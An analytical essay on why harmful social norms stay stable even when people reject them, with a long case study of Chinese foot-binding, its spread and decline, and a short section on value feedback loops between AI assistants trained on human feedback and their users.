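# Stable harmful social norms as precedents for values held in place by AI feedback

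## What makes a norm stable although people reject it

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Most norms are useful or at worst a nuisance, but a few have done great harm and still lasted for generations, including foot-binding in China, dueling in Europe and America, and the cutting of girls' genitals in parts of Africa. Many people who followed these customs disliked them, or would have dropped them if others had too.

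The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and unpopular, and that norms rarely arose for the purpose they now serve. Both points cast doubt on an older theory that norms last because they benefit the group. Philosophers and economists instead start from the individual and ask what each person has reason to do, given what they expect of others. This approach is also relevant to a newer worry about AI systems that learn their values from people and influence those people in turn.

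### Equilibrium, convention and social norm

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a state in which no one can do better by changing only their own behavior. Drivers in a country where everyone keeps to the right are in equilibrium, since anyone who switched to the left alone would risk a crash. An equilibrium need not be good for the people in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if neither betrayed the other.

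A convention is a shared way of acting that each follows because the others do, where another way would have served as well or better. Greetings are the everyday example: some groups shake hands, others bow, and either works so long as people agree on one. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, building on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats it as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lays out. For handshakes they come to this:

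1. Everyone shakes hands.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about who does what.
4. Each prefers that everyone shake hands, provided nearly everyone does.
5. Each would likewise have preferred that everyone bow, had nearly everyone bowed.

All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

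Condition 5 captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people need not be aware of the alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still a convention, because it emerged by historical accident and they could have learned another with about the same effort. If Burge is right, whether a custom is arbitrary depends on the situation, and people can follow an arbitrary custom while believing that no alternative is possible.

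*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) defines a social norm by two expectations and a preference. For example, a woman who has borrowed her neighbor's ladder believes that people around her generally return favors (an empirical expectation). She also believes that they think she ought to return this one, and may think less of her if she does not (a normative expectation). She prefers to return the favor provided she holds both beliefs (a conditional preference). A convention needs only the empirical expectation and the conditional preference. The normative expectation is a belief about what other people believe or approve of (a second-order belief), and it can be wrong.

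The line between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see that others expect and want them to conform will feel that they ought to. But the two differ in whom a breach harms. Someone who bows where others shake hands mostly embarrasses himself, while breaking a norm harms the people who keep it, which gives them a motive to punish.

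Bicchieri predicts that people will follow the group when their own opinion of a norm conflicts with what they think the group demands, and she cites consistent findings from social psychology. On her account, private rejection, meaning disapproval that people do not show in public, can therefore be widespread without weakening a norm.

Her harshest example is honor killing, the murder of a woman by relatives who believe she has dishonored the family. If we assume for simplicity that all other families act alike, the outcomes for one family rank as follows.

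| | Others all keep the code | Others have all dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Family keeps the code | second best | third best |
| Family drops the code | worst | best |

A family that spares its daughter while others keep the code faces ridicule and ostracism, and its unmarried girls will find no husbands. If others have dropped the code, a family that kills suffers for it and gains no standing. Each family therefore does best by doing what the others do, which gives the situation two equilibria. Every family prefers the one without killing, but no family can reach it alone. The one with killing is an unendorsed equilibrium, meaning that most of the people who maintain it would reject it if they could all change together. Bicchieri warns that this ranking holds only for a community that is abandoning the code. Where no such code exists, a man who introduces it might gain from being first,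 and a payoff table can't show whether a community is adopting the code or leaving it.

### Four properties that come apart

People who discuss such norms often confuse the claims that a norm is stable, arbitrary, harmful or unendorsed. A stable norm survives occasional breaches. A harmful norm leaves its followers or other people worse off. An unendorsed norm is one that its followers would abandon if they could decide together.

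It is more useful to call a norm arbitrary when some alternative would have served about the same purpose at least as well than when another equilibrium was merely available. Bicchieri points out that every norm has at least one rival equilibrium, the state in which nobody follows it. Arbitrariness also comes in degrees. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely an outcome was to emerge, and finds almost everything at least a little conventional.

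None of the four implies another, as some small cases bring out.

| Example | Stable | Arbitrary | Harmful | Unendorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning favors | yes | no | no | no |
| Monday or Friday as a third day off | no | yes | no | no |
| A bigots' boycott of a minority's shops | no | no | yes | no |
| An informal ban on watering lawns in a drought, which most households resent | no | no | no | yes |
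| An honor code that the killers themselves dread | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) is the source of two of these examples, the four-day working week and the boycott. With a four-day week, the extra day off could be Monday or Friday, and people mostly want everyone to pick the same one. Yet each would slightly prefer to be in the minority, to avoid the crowds, so the pattern never quite settles. The boycott is one of Schelling's examples of how a group that organizes itself successfully may harm everyone else. Its members want it to hold, but each is tempted to shop where the bargains are while the others stay away, so it collapses without policing. The lawn-sprinkling ban, by contrast, benefits the neighborhood, but most residents would vote against it, and people are already breaking it by sprinkling at night.

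The boycott also raises the question of whom a norm harms. The stability of a custom that hurts outsiders needs no special explanation if its followers benefit from it. Stability is puzzling only when the followers themselves lose and would abandon the custom together if they could. Much of the dispute about the historical cases is over which of these descriptions fits.

### Three ways a norm can lack endorsement

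A norm can remain stable through pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people privately reject the norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. Bicchieri describes how this develops. People look to others for cues about proper behavior, but they can see what others do and not why. Nobody speaks frankly, for fear of being shunned. Each person knows that she conforms because of social pressure but assumes that everyone else conforms out of conviction, because people tend to explain others' conduct by their beliefs and their own by circumstances. She therefore concludes that she is unusual in rejecting the norm and conforms, and her conformity misleads the next person.

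Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found such a gap among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When offered a reward for estimating how many others in their session had agreed, about three-quarters of the men guessed too low. A man could guess too low and still believe that most of the others agreed, so the figures are stronger evidence of misjudgment than of pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

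A related idea, from the economist Timur Kuran, is preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference one does not hold because of social pressure. This contributes to pluralistic ignorance, but each can occur without the other. People can mislead one another by conforming silently, without stating anything false, and they can keep professing a view that everybody knows is insincere if they would be penalized for stopping.

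Bicchieri thinks publishing the truth is only part of what it takes to end a norm that rests on a mistake. People must believe the new information and also believe that others will act on it, because neighbors who privately reject the norm may still punish the first person to break it.

The second way a norm can stay stable is that people know it is bad but cannot abandon it individually. In 1969, after a Boston hockey player suffered a brain injury from a stick, *Newsweek* asked why professionals played without helmets. One player, whom Schelling quotes, said it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. A teammate of the injured man announced that he would start wearing one, but Schelling notes that he did not.

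Schelling distinguishes two situations that look alike to the people in them. In the first, people are stuck in the worse of two equilibria. They have to switch together, but once they have, nobody has a reason to go back. In the second, the better arrangement is not an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and only lasting enforcement will maintain it. Hockey helmets could be an example of either. If players avoid helmets for fear of ridicule, the ridicule should fade once most of them wear one. If a helmet slows a player down, as many believed, each may still want to take his off after everyone else has put one on, so the league has to keep its rule.

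An example with invented numbers shows what a concerted switch requires. Let *x* be the share of other people who have given up a custom. Suppose that keeping it is worth 1 + *x* to a person and giving it up is worth 3*x*. When everyone keeps the custom, each person gets 1, and anyone who gave it up alone would get 0. When everyone has given it up, each gets 3, and anyone who kept it alone would get 2. Both states are equilibria, and everybody prefers the second. The two payoffs are equal at *x* = 1/2. Past that tipping point, even people who never agreed to switch do better by giving up the custom, and it collapses without further pressure. A reform movement larger than one third already benefits its members even if no one else joins, but until it reaches one half, each member would gain still more by returning to the old custom while the rest held firm. Schelling draws both thresholds as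 features of a whole family of such situations.

The last and most contentious way is that people may approve of a norm only because they grew up under it. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, says people have them when they perpetuate, or content themselves with, their own oppression and deprivation. A common example comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who spoke with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They had no electricity, teachers or bus service, and did not think this was bad because they had known no other way of living.

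Approval of this kind is the hardest to call unendorsed, because the people concerned do endorse the norm, and a secret ballot would reveal no hidden majority against it. Anyone who wants to discount their approval needs a standard other than what they say, and each candidate standard has problems. The political theorist Jon Elster judged preferences by how they arose, and held that a preference adjusted to fit one's circumstances is not autonomous. But upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, including the critic's, and some adjustment is healthy, as in Nussbaum's example of a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird. Nussbaum instead judged preferences by what people have a right to expect in central areas of life, arguing in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that any defense of universal norms has to draw distinctions among the things people actually desire.

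Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, accepts that the concept of adaptive preferences is useful against injustice but objects to Nussbaum's way of defining it. She argues that a government fails to respect people if it refuses to recognize as valuable any preference that conflicts with its list of goods, even if it forces nothing on anyone. Khader, who defends a definition based on well-being, concedes that what looks like adaptation may be a different idea of the good life or a sensible response to bad conditions. According to the philosopher Hugh Breakey, few commentators are willing to deny such preferences all moral weight.

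Asking people again after they have lived under an alternative helps when they can compare the two norms. But a generation raised only under the new norm may approve of it for the same reason their grandparents approved of the old one.

### Why the question arises for AI

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this method arguably the most common approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A system's alignment target is the values or preferences that developers train it to serve.

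The system also influences its users. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which writing alongside an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short dialogues with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. Such influence can be welcome, as in the conspiracy result, but it becomes a concern when a system learns values from people and then influences the values it will learn next. This feedback loop could settle into a value equilibrium, a stable pattern in what a society says it values and acts on. It could also end in lock-in, where one set of values dominates and is very hard to change. The three researchers' mathematical model scores values by how well they fit prevailing conditions, not by whether people would endorse them.

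All three ways a norm can lack endorsement could conceivably occur with AI assistants. Users might get a false picture from their assistants of what other people think. They might dislike how things are changing but be unable to opt out, because employers, schools and friends all rely on the same systems. Or they might grow up with an assistant and approve of the values they absorbed from it. This last case would be especially awkward for developers, because they measure and train on approval. Users who are content with their assistants for good reasons could give the same ratings as users who are content because the assistants helped to raise them.

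## Foot-binding as a marriage convention

Foot-binding, the Chinese custom of wrapping girls' feet so tightly that they could not grow, lasted for about a thousand years and then disappeared within a few decades. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) argues that the custom lasted because families expected prospective in-laws to insist on it, and ended quickly once they could expect otherwise. If he is right, foot-binding was an unendorsed equilibrium, and a fairly hopeful example because the people stuck in it found a way out.

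### The practice and its spread

Binding usually started when a girl was between five and eight. An older woman, most often her mother, bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel, and wrapped the foot in bandages that stayed on day and night. She removed the bandages one to three times a week, washed the foot, and rewrapped it more tightly, according to Hektoen International (2022), a journal of medical humanities. The aim was a foot 7.5 to 10 centimeters long, according to Cartwright's *Foot-Binding*.

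Not every girl went through the extreme form of foot-binding. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) draws on interviews with more than 7,600 elderly women in inland China. Many described a cycle of binding, unbinding and rebinding, which was possible as long as the arch of the foot had not broken.

Infections in bound feet could spread to the bone or the blood. Hektoen International describes a patient in 1893 who lost one foot to gangrene and needed the other amputated. It also repeats an estimate that about a tenth of girls died. Mackie gives the same figure, but he takes it from a general history of China and qualifies it with "perhaps", so it is best treated as a guess.

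The lasting damage is better documented. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a random sample of 193 Beijing women aged 70 and over. The Museum of the City of San Francisco reports that among those aged 80 and over, 38 percent of the women with bound feet had fallen in the past year, compared with 19 percent of those with normal feet. These women had outlived most of their generation, so the sample probably misses the worst injuries.

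The first clear record of foot-binding dates from the eleventh century, when a poet praised a dancer in "the palace style". A later tradition credits it to a favorite dancer of Li Yu, a tenth-century emperor. During and after the Song dynasty (960–1279), binding spread from the court to the upper classes and then to everyone else, and from the imperial capitals to the rest of the empire. It also became more severe, eventually leaving women unable to dance. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) it was normal, and by 1835 it affected 50 to 80 percent of women, depending on the area. The exceptions were among the poorest families, wherever they needed women to work in the fields or workshops.

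The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century and did not bind feet themselves, tried to ban the custom. Mackie dates their early attempt to 1665 and says it failed entirely, despite intimidating penalties. Another edict failed in 1847. Cartwright dates the early bans to 1645 and 1662, and adds that the emperor withdrew the second in 1668 because parents were successfully resisting it. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought binding useless but felt obliged to conform for the sake of a proper marriage.

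### From the palace to ordinary families

Mackie assumes that people strongly want to raise their own biological children. Unlike women, men cannot be sure which children are theirs, so they look for signs that a wife will be faithful, and families with daughters advertise such signs. The problem is extreme for an emperor who supports several thousand women, because they have reason to seek more available lovers. He therefore has reason to go to great lengths to stop them, and a woman who can hardly walk is easier to guard. Mackie also speculates that slave traders may have been the first to bind girls' feet, to keep them from running away.

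The weakest part of Mackie's account is the claim that foot-binding began as a way to control women. Chinese writers did say over the centuries that binding kept women secluded and faithful, but people can find such a purpose for a custom long after it began. And if the first women with bound feet were dancers who still performed, the binding can't have hobbled them much. Mackie allows that taste may have played a secondary role, but infers from his theory that control "must have been primary". Little in the rest of the account depends on this claim, because the mechanism that kept the custom going would work whatever had started it.

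Foot-binding then spread down the social ranks. Where a few men at the top take many wives and concubines, families just below compete to supply them and copy whatever the palace requires. Their daughters marry upward, which leaves a shortage of women in their own rank. Families one rank lower fill the gap and copy the custom in turn, and so on down to the poorest who can afford it. Girls competed by having smaller feet than others, so families kept pushing the size down.

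By the time binding reached ordinary families, its original purpose no longer applied, since a farmer with one wife had no harem to guard. Both spouses would have been better off if the wife had been healthy enough to work more and bear children more safely, but neither could abandon the custom alone. Mackie compares their situation to that of a theater audience in which the tallest people sit in the front row and stand up to see better, so everyone behind them has to stand too. Even if the tall people later leave, the rest remain standing, because anyone who sits down alone cannot see the stage.

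Mackie argues that a marriage convention explains facts about foot-binding that older theories do not. Such a convention should be nearly universal among people who marry one another and may be absent among their neighbors. That fits the Han Chinese, most of whom bound feet, and the Manchus, who lived among them and did not. A convention also explains why families who opposed the custom practiced it, which theories based on erotic taste or the display of wealth do not. Male domination, another proposed cause, existed in many societies that never bound feet and outlasted foot-binding in China.

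Mackie adds a second mechanism, the belief trap, which is a belief that people cannot revise because they think testing it is too risky. In one of his examples, which concerns genital cutting, the Bambara of Mali believed that contact with the clitoris during intercourse would kill a man, and few couples would risk testing that. A Chinese mother who suspected that an unbound girl could still marry could likewise test the idea only by risking her own daughter's chances of marriage. If she turned out to be wrong, it would be too late to start binding.

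Mackie suggests that a culturally isolated group in a belief trap may also forget that any other way of living is possible, and he thinks that exposure to foreign customs may have helped to end foot-binding. This fits China less well than he implies. Han families lived for two and a half centuries under Manchu rulers whose women had natural feet, and they could see unbound women among their own poor. They knew that women could live with natural feet, but they could not easily learn how a respectable Han girl with natural feet would fare when her parents looked for a husband.

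### A worked example

A simple model with invented payoffs shows how such a convention holds and how it can break. Let *p* be the share of possible in-laws who demand bound feet, and suppose the rest insist on natural feet. A good match adds 10 to a family's payoff, and the pain and injury of binding subtract 3. The expected payoff is then 10*p* − 3 for binding a daughter's feet and 10(1 − *p*) for leaving them natural. Suppose also that families want a daughter-in-law to have the same kind of feet they choose for their own daughters.

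| Share of in-laws who demand bound feet | Binding pays | Not binding pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7 | 0 |
| 65 percent | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 60 percent | 3 | 4 |
| 0 percent | −3 | 10 |

If every family binds, each gets 7, and a family that stopped alone would get 0. If no family binds, each gets 10, and a family that started alone would get −3. Universal binding and no binding are therefore both equilibria, but every family is better off with no binding. Binding and not binding have equal payoffs when the share of families that still demand binding, *p*, is 0.65, so the tipping point comes when 35 percent have dropped the demand.

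Now suppose that 40 percent of families pledge not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This lowers *p* to 0.6, so every other family gets 3 from binding and 4 from not binding. As these families switch, *p* falls further and the advantage of natural feet grows, until nobody binds. Wanting their daughters to marry well is enough to make the families outside the pledge switch, even if they disagree with the pledge and have nothing against the custom.

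Much of the association's effect comes from the promise about sons. If members left their daughters' feet unbound but still accepted brides with bound feet, a bound girl could marry into any family. Binding would then always be worth 7, and the remaining families would not stop until more than 70 percent had joined.

Even with both promises, joining the pledge takes some faith, because members get 4 instead of their earlier 7 until the others follow. Joining therefore makes sense mainly for people who expect others to follow, or who put the harm of binding above 6, so that even a good match with bound feet is worth less than 4 to them. Girls married years after the age at which their feet would have been bound, which helped by giving other families time to change their minds.

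Education makes the task easier. If people come to rate the harm of binding at 5, the tipping point drops from 35 percent of families to 25 percent. But education alone would be enough only if they rated the harm above 10, because a family that stopped alone would still lose the whole value of a match. Mackie therefore warned reformers that a campaign can change many minds without changing any behavior until everyone switches at once.

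Unlike this example, Mackie's diagram shows binding becoming more valuable as others give it up, because small feet then stand out more. This raises the tipping point. As in Schelling's diagrams, a pledge group can then benefit its own members while it is still too small to lead everyone else to stop binding, so it recruits and spreads information until the tipping point falls below its size.

The example also suggests why the imperial edicts failed. When everyone demands bound feet, a family that obeys a ban loses 7, so a smaller expected penalty would not change its choice. Once the share who demand them has fallen to 70 percent, a penalty of slightly more than 1 is enough. The Nationalist government's ban of 1912 fits this account, since it followed years of campaigning and succeeded in many places. But poor enforcement could explain the early failures just as well, since almost any popular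 custom would survive a ban that the emperor withdrew within a few years.

### The pledge societies

Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874, for their own converts. They borrowed the pledge from American campaigners against alcohol, and members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In 1895 Western women in Shanghai founded the Natural Foot Society to reach the non-Christian elite. Chinese reformers set up the headquarters of their own Anti-Footbinding Society in the same city in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet and that the custom was making China look ridiculous abroad. They also explained its harms in terms that made sense in Chinese culture. By 1908 leading Chinese opinion had turned against binding, and a committee of Chinese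 women took over the Natural Foot Society.

Mackie gives two reasons to doubt that foot-binding simply faded as China modernized. First, Doolittle thought in 1865 that only poverty kept foot-binding from becoming universal within a generation or two, so growing prosperity should have spread it. Second, other marriage customs changed slowly. In a survey of city dwellers, parents had arranged 54 percent of marriages between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 20 percent in the early 1950s.

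These are good arguments against general modernization as the cause, but they do not show that the pledges were responsible. China had around 400 million people, so 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand, far below any plausible tipping point for the whole country. Mackie answers that marriage markets were local and overlapping, so a pledge society could tip the leading families of one city, and their relatives and in-laws could carry the change elsewhere. That is plausible for the urban elite but harder to believe for villages, because the anthropologist Hill Gates found that the rural women she surveyed almost never remembered receiving any propaganda against binding. Mackie replies in a note that the societies may have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite.

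### How quickly foot-binding ended

The convention account predicts that foot-binding would end quickly wherever it ended. Mackie's most striking evidence comes from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking that the sociologist Sidney Gamble studied. According to Mackie, the share of the population with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

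The years in Mackie's sentence are almost certainly years of birth. If they were calendar years, no woman in Tinghsien would have had bound feet by 1919, yet the 1929 survey, in Cartwright's summary, found binding almost universal among women over 40 and present in about half of all females. Women over 40 in 1929 had been born before 1889, which matches the figure of 99 percent. Girls born in 1919 were already about ten, past the usual age for binding, so their age does not explain the zero.

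Read this way, the figures still show a fast collapse, but a later one. Nearly all girls born in 1899, who reached binding age around 1905, had their feet bound, while none of those born in 1919, who reached it around 1925, did. Families thus stopped binding girls' feet within about twenty years, after centuries of the custom, although half the women in the area were still living with its effects. The later dates also make the cause harder to identify, because the period includes the 1912 ban and years of economic change as well as the campaigns.

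Alice Evans reports in *What led to the demise of foot binding* that the share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68 to 11 percent between 1905 and 1920. Fifteen years is too short for a generation to die out, so many grown women must have unbound their feet. Japan ruled the island at the time and was outlawing the practice, so Taiwan is weak evidence for what voluntary pledges can do.

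Foot-binding lasted longer in much of inland China than Mackie thought. In a later essay, *Female Genital Cutting*, Mackie claims that it had ended for the vast majority by 1911. Yet most of the women in Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's data were born between 1905 and 1942, and about 57 percent of those born before 1943 had had bound feet at some time, typically from the age of about five. Most of these bindings must have taken place after 1910. The share of women who had been bound declined over the first half of the century, at different rates in different counties. This gradual decline is compatible with a sudden end in each village, if villages abandoned the custom at different times. Gates's survey offers some support for this, since she too found that binding ended rapidly wherever it ended.

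### Whether bound feet improved a girl's match

Mackie's whole account rests on the marriage market, and his evidence about it consists mostly of what people said. In all periods when foot-binding flourished, families said they did it to secure a proper marriage for their daughters. This is good evidence of what they believed, but Mackie does not compare the marriages of girls with bound and natural feet, so he has no direct evidence that binding improved a girl's match. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips note that later interviews suggest binding made no significant difference to the marriages of most rural women in the early twentieth century.

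A convention can rest on a false belief if people act on it. The payoffs in the example would then describe what parents expected, and foot-binding would have been even more wasteful than Mackie supposed. The remedy would also have been different. Families had to change together if in-laws really did insist on bound feet, but if parents were mistaken about what in-laws wanted, much as in pluralistic ignorance, news of unbound girls who had married well might have been enough to end the practice.

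The belief seems to have outlived the practice, which is harder to reconcile with Mackie's account. He holds that families stopped binding because they no longer expected it to help their daughters marry. But the women in these interviews still believed that binding led to a better marriage, and the anthropologist Melissa Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that their mothers probably believed it too. She infers the mothers' views from what their daughters said many decades later, so the mothers may have changed their minds without telling anyone. If they had not, something other than the marriage market led them to stop, and the main candidate is a fall in the value of the handwork that girls did at home.

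## Foot-binding as a way to keep girls at handwork

The handwork explanation comes from three anthropologists, Laurel Bossen, Hill Gates and Melissa Brown. Village girls spun thread and wove cloth at home, and a small child who can run about will not sit at a spinning wheel for long. The Canadian Anthropology Society's notice of Bossen and Gates's 2017 book, *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, describes binding as a reliable way to make small children "sit still and work with their hands". On this account, families stopped binding when factory thread and cloth became so cheap that the handwork was no longer worth doing.

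*Bound Feet, Young Hands*, by Bossen and Gates, begins with a woman from Shaanxi province whose mother bound her feet when she was seven. Her mother told her that her feet were too big and nobody would want her, made her walk home from the fields, and sat her down to spin. She later spun for other villagers, who paid her in money or steamed bread. Although her mother talked about marriage, the immediate result of the binding was that the girl was put to work spinning.

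### The interviews

The book draws on about 1,800 interviews, and the papers on larger pooled samples. Gates surveyed 4,973 women in ten counties of Sichuan province in the early 1990s. Between 2006 and 2011 the three anthropologists surveyed another 2,710 in eleven other inland provinces. They asked to interview every mentally capable woman in a village who was old enough to belong to a generation in which some women had bound feet, and most agreed. They asked about each woman's feet, her work before marriage, and the property of her parents and in-laws.

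These women were recalling childhoods from half a century or more before. The mothers who had decided to bind their feet were dead, so the surveys record only what daughters believed about their mothers' motives. The surveys also leave out women who had died or moved to a city, and the coast, where the custom had ended decades earlier. Fewer than 4 percent of the women came from the educated elite. The evidence therefore covers the last generation to have bound feet, in the places where the custom lasted longest.

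### How closely binding followed paid work

*Economic correlates of footbinding* compares girls who earned something by handwork with girls who did not, adjusting for county, birth year, family property and other factors. Those who earned something were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet across the eleven provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan.

The paper's regression coefficients, 0.48 and 0.50, look more impressive. They correspond to odds ratios of about 1.6 in both samples. The odds are the chance that a girl's feet were bound divided by the chance that they were not. Both sets of figures can be right, because the same odds ratio changes the probability less where nearly all girls have bound feet. If 49 percent of girls without paid handwork had bound feet, an odds ratio of 1.6 implies 61 percent of girls with paid handwork, or 1.24 times as many. If 88 percent did, it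 implies 92 percent, or 1.05 times as many. An odds ratio from one study is therefore not directly comparable with a ratio of probabilities from another.

By either measure the link is modest. When the researchers re-estimated it on thousands of random resamplings of the data, the Sichuan result remained statistically significant, but the result for the eleven provinces narrowly missed significance. Other factors mattered more in the eleven provinces. Having a mother with bound feet raised a girl's odds of being bound about sixfold. Each later year of birth cut those odds by about a quarter, so being born two years later made more difference than doing paid handwork.

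This comparison is a weak test of the main claim, that binding ended where the market for handwork collapsed, because adjusting for county and birth year removes much of the effect that a new railway would have had. The paper's evidence for the claim is the uneven timing of the decline, the recollections of old traders, and women's reports that raw cotton came to sell for more than homespun thread. Brown told the Harvard Gazette about a site two days' walk from the nearest textile mill. Porters had to carry factory cloth there on shoulder poles, so homespun was still cheaper and girls went on making it.

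It is also uncertain whether binding made girls more productive. Among 137 women who could say how much cotton they had spun, those with bound feet had spun about as much per day as the others. This is evidence against the old belief that girls with bound feet were an economic burden, but it doesn't support the idea that binding raised output. Binding seemed to help in only one county, where girls with bound feet and no schooling spun an estimated 252 to 320 grams a day, more than the 217 grams that Thomas Jefferson recorded for the girls he enslaved.

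The ages also fit this explanation poorly. Girls had their feet bound at about five but learned to spin at a median age of about eleven, and the median time from first binding to first unbinding was four years. Many girls may therefore have had their feet unbound, at least for a while, before they first spun. These figures come from different groups of women, and some girls must have started other handwork earlier, since Brown thinks that those who sold their work were probably feeding themselves by the age of eight. Still, many families bound a girl's feet years before she used a spinning wheel, which is hard to explain if the purpose was to keep her at it.

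### Whether bound girls married better

Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues compared the household each woman left with the one she joined (*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, 2012). They gave a household two points for owning land and one each for a house and a draft animal. About 31 percent of the women married into a household with a higher score, 22 percent into one with a lower score, and just under half into one with the same score. Binding was not necessary for marriage, because 99 percent of the women married, while only 66 percent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet.

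One of their cases is a woman they call Ms. Wang, born in Hubei province in 1926. When Wang was six or seven, her mother, who did the family's weaving, died, and an uncle bound Wang's feet soon afterwards. Her older sister's feet had not been bound until she was twelve. Wang wove hemp into grain bags, each of which sold for enough to buy a family of eight rice for ten days. Her relatives kept her at home until she was 24, about six years past the usual age for marriage, and then married her into a much poorer family, which she still resented at 83. The researchers think her family may have delayed the marriage because her work was so valuable, but they note that war and revolution could also explain the delay.

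In Sichuan, but not elsewhere, the study found a general link between having bound feet at marriage and marrying up. Brown later told the Harvard Gazette that only two of 28 counties showed a link, but the paper reports that in five of the ten Sichuan counties, brides with bound feet were more likely to join a household that owned at least one of the three kinds of property. The two figures may come from different tests.

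The negative results are weaker than they sound, partly because the samples were small. One of the main tests included more than 1,000 Sichuan women whose feet were still bound when they married, but only about 105 from the north, 45 from the southwest and fewer than ten from the central provinces. The link appeared in Sichuan, the only region with enough women to reveal a modest one. The scoring also hides some possible benefits. Families with more property were more likely to bind, and a girl whose parents owned land, a house and an ox already had the top score, so bound feet could not raise it, though they might have helped her keep it.

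Mackie's convention account also does not predict that bound girls will marry up. Where every family binds, a girl with bound feet marries at her own level, and only a girl with natural feet does worse. To test this, researchers would need data on marriages from a time when natural feet were rare. Brown and colleagues kept only birth cohorts in which at least half the girls had been bound, but once half the girls in a place have natural feet, few in-laws may still object to them. The study is good evidence that binding did little to improve the marriages of most village brides near the end of the custom, but much weaker evidence about its effect in 1850.

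When asked why families bound feet, women most often mentioned tradition, custom or popularity, and 35.7 percent mentioned marriage. Few outside the central provinces mentioned appearance. One would expect these answers from people following a convention. Brown and colleagues respond that people seldom know their own motives well, and that the women were small children when their feet were bound.

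### Examinations, brides and crops

In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, the economists Fan and Wu also connect foot-binding with work, but they think binding reduced the work women could do, and they don't see work as its purpose. They trace the rise of foot-binding to the examinations that selected government officials. Fewer than a tenth of officials came through the examinations before the Song dynasty, but more than half did under the Song. Only men could take them, and a clever man could rise above his family's rank. Men therefore came to differ more in what they could offer as husbands, while women still had only their family's standing to offer. Women from similar families began to compete for the most promising men, and binding was one way to compete.

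A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Within one social class, let *p* be the share of men with talent, *G* the gain to a woman from marrying a talented man rather than an ordinary one, and *c* the cost of binding. Talented men prefer brides with bound feet. If a share *r* of women bind, and *r* is larger than *p*, each has a chance of *p*/*r* of marrying a talented man. More families take up binding until the expected gain, *pG*/*r*, has fallen to the cost, so

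*r* = *pG*/*c*,

or everyone binds if this is more than 1. With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *G* = 4 and *c* = 1, 40 percent of women bind. If the share of talented men doubles, 80 percent bind, and if the cost doubles instead, 20 percent do.

In this contest women are worse off than if nobody bound. Without binding, each would have a one-in-ten chance of a talented husband, worth 0.4 to her. When 40 percent bind, those who do gain 1 on average, which only covers the cost of binding, and the rest gain nothing. A pledge not to bind would not hold, because if no one else bound, a family that did would be sure of a talented son-in-law and come out 3 ahead. In Mackie's account binding stays gone once it has ended, but here each family would be tempted to start again, as in Schelling's cases where only lasting enforcement helps. Binding would end for good only if men's preferences, the rewards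 of talent or the cost of binding changed.

Fan and Wu tested the model on reports that county governments sent to the Chinese interior ministry between 1931 and 1934, which described how common binding had been before the government's campaign against it. They classed 148 counties in four provinces as having high or low rates of binding. They used a county's quota of places in the entry-level examination as a proxy for competition over husbands. Their proxy for the labor lost to binding was the county's suitability for rice rather than wheat, since rice took about twice as much labor per hectare and relied more on women and children.

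Both results matched the model's predictions. A one-standard-deviation increase in examination places (on a logarithmic scale) made a county 17 percentage points more likely to report widespread binding. A one-standard-deviation shift in suitability toward rice made it 5.7 percentage points less likely.

The examination figure depends heavily on the method. A plain comparison of counties gives only about 3 to 5 points. Fan and Wu got 17 by comparing counties by their distance from old military garrisons, because the Qing dynasty had abolished its predecessor's garrisons and given their examination places to nearby counties. This works only if that distance did not affect binding in some other way. The rice result is statistically weak in the full sample, though stronger in the two southern provinces. Having only four provinces also makes it hard to judge how precise any of the estimates are.

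In 32 of the county reports, officials also gave reasons. They mostly mentioned women's labor where binding was rare, but they mentioned beauty, marriage and tradition where it was common.

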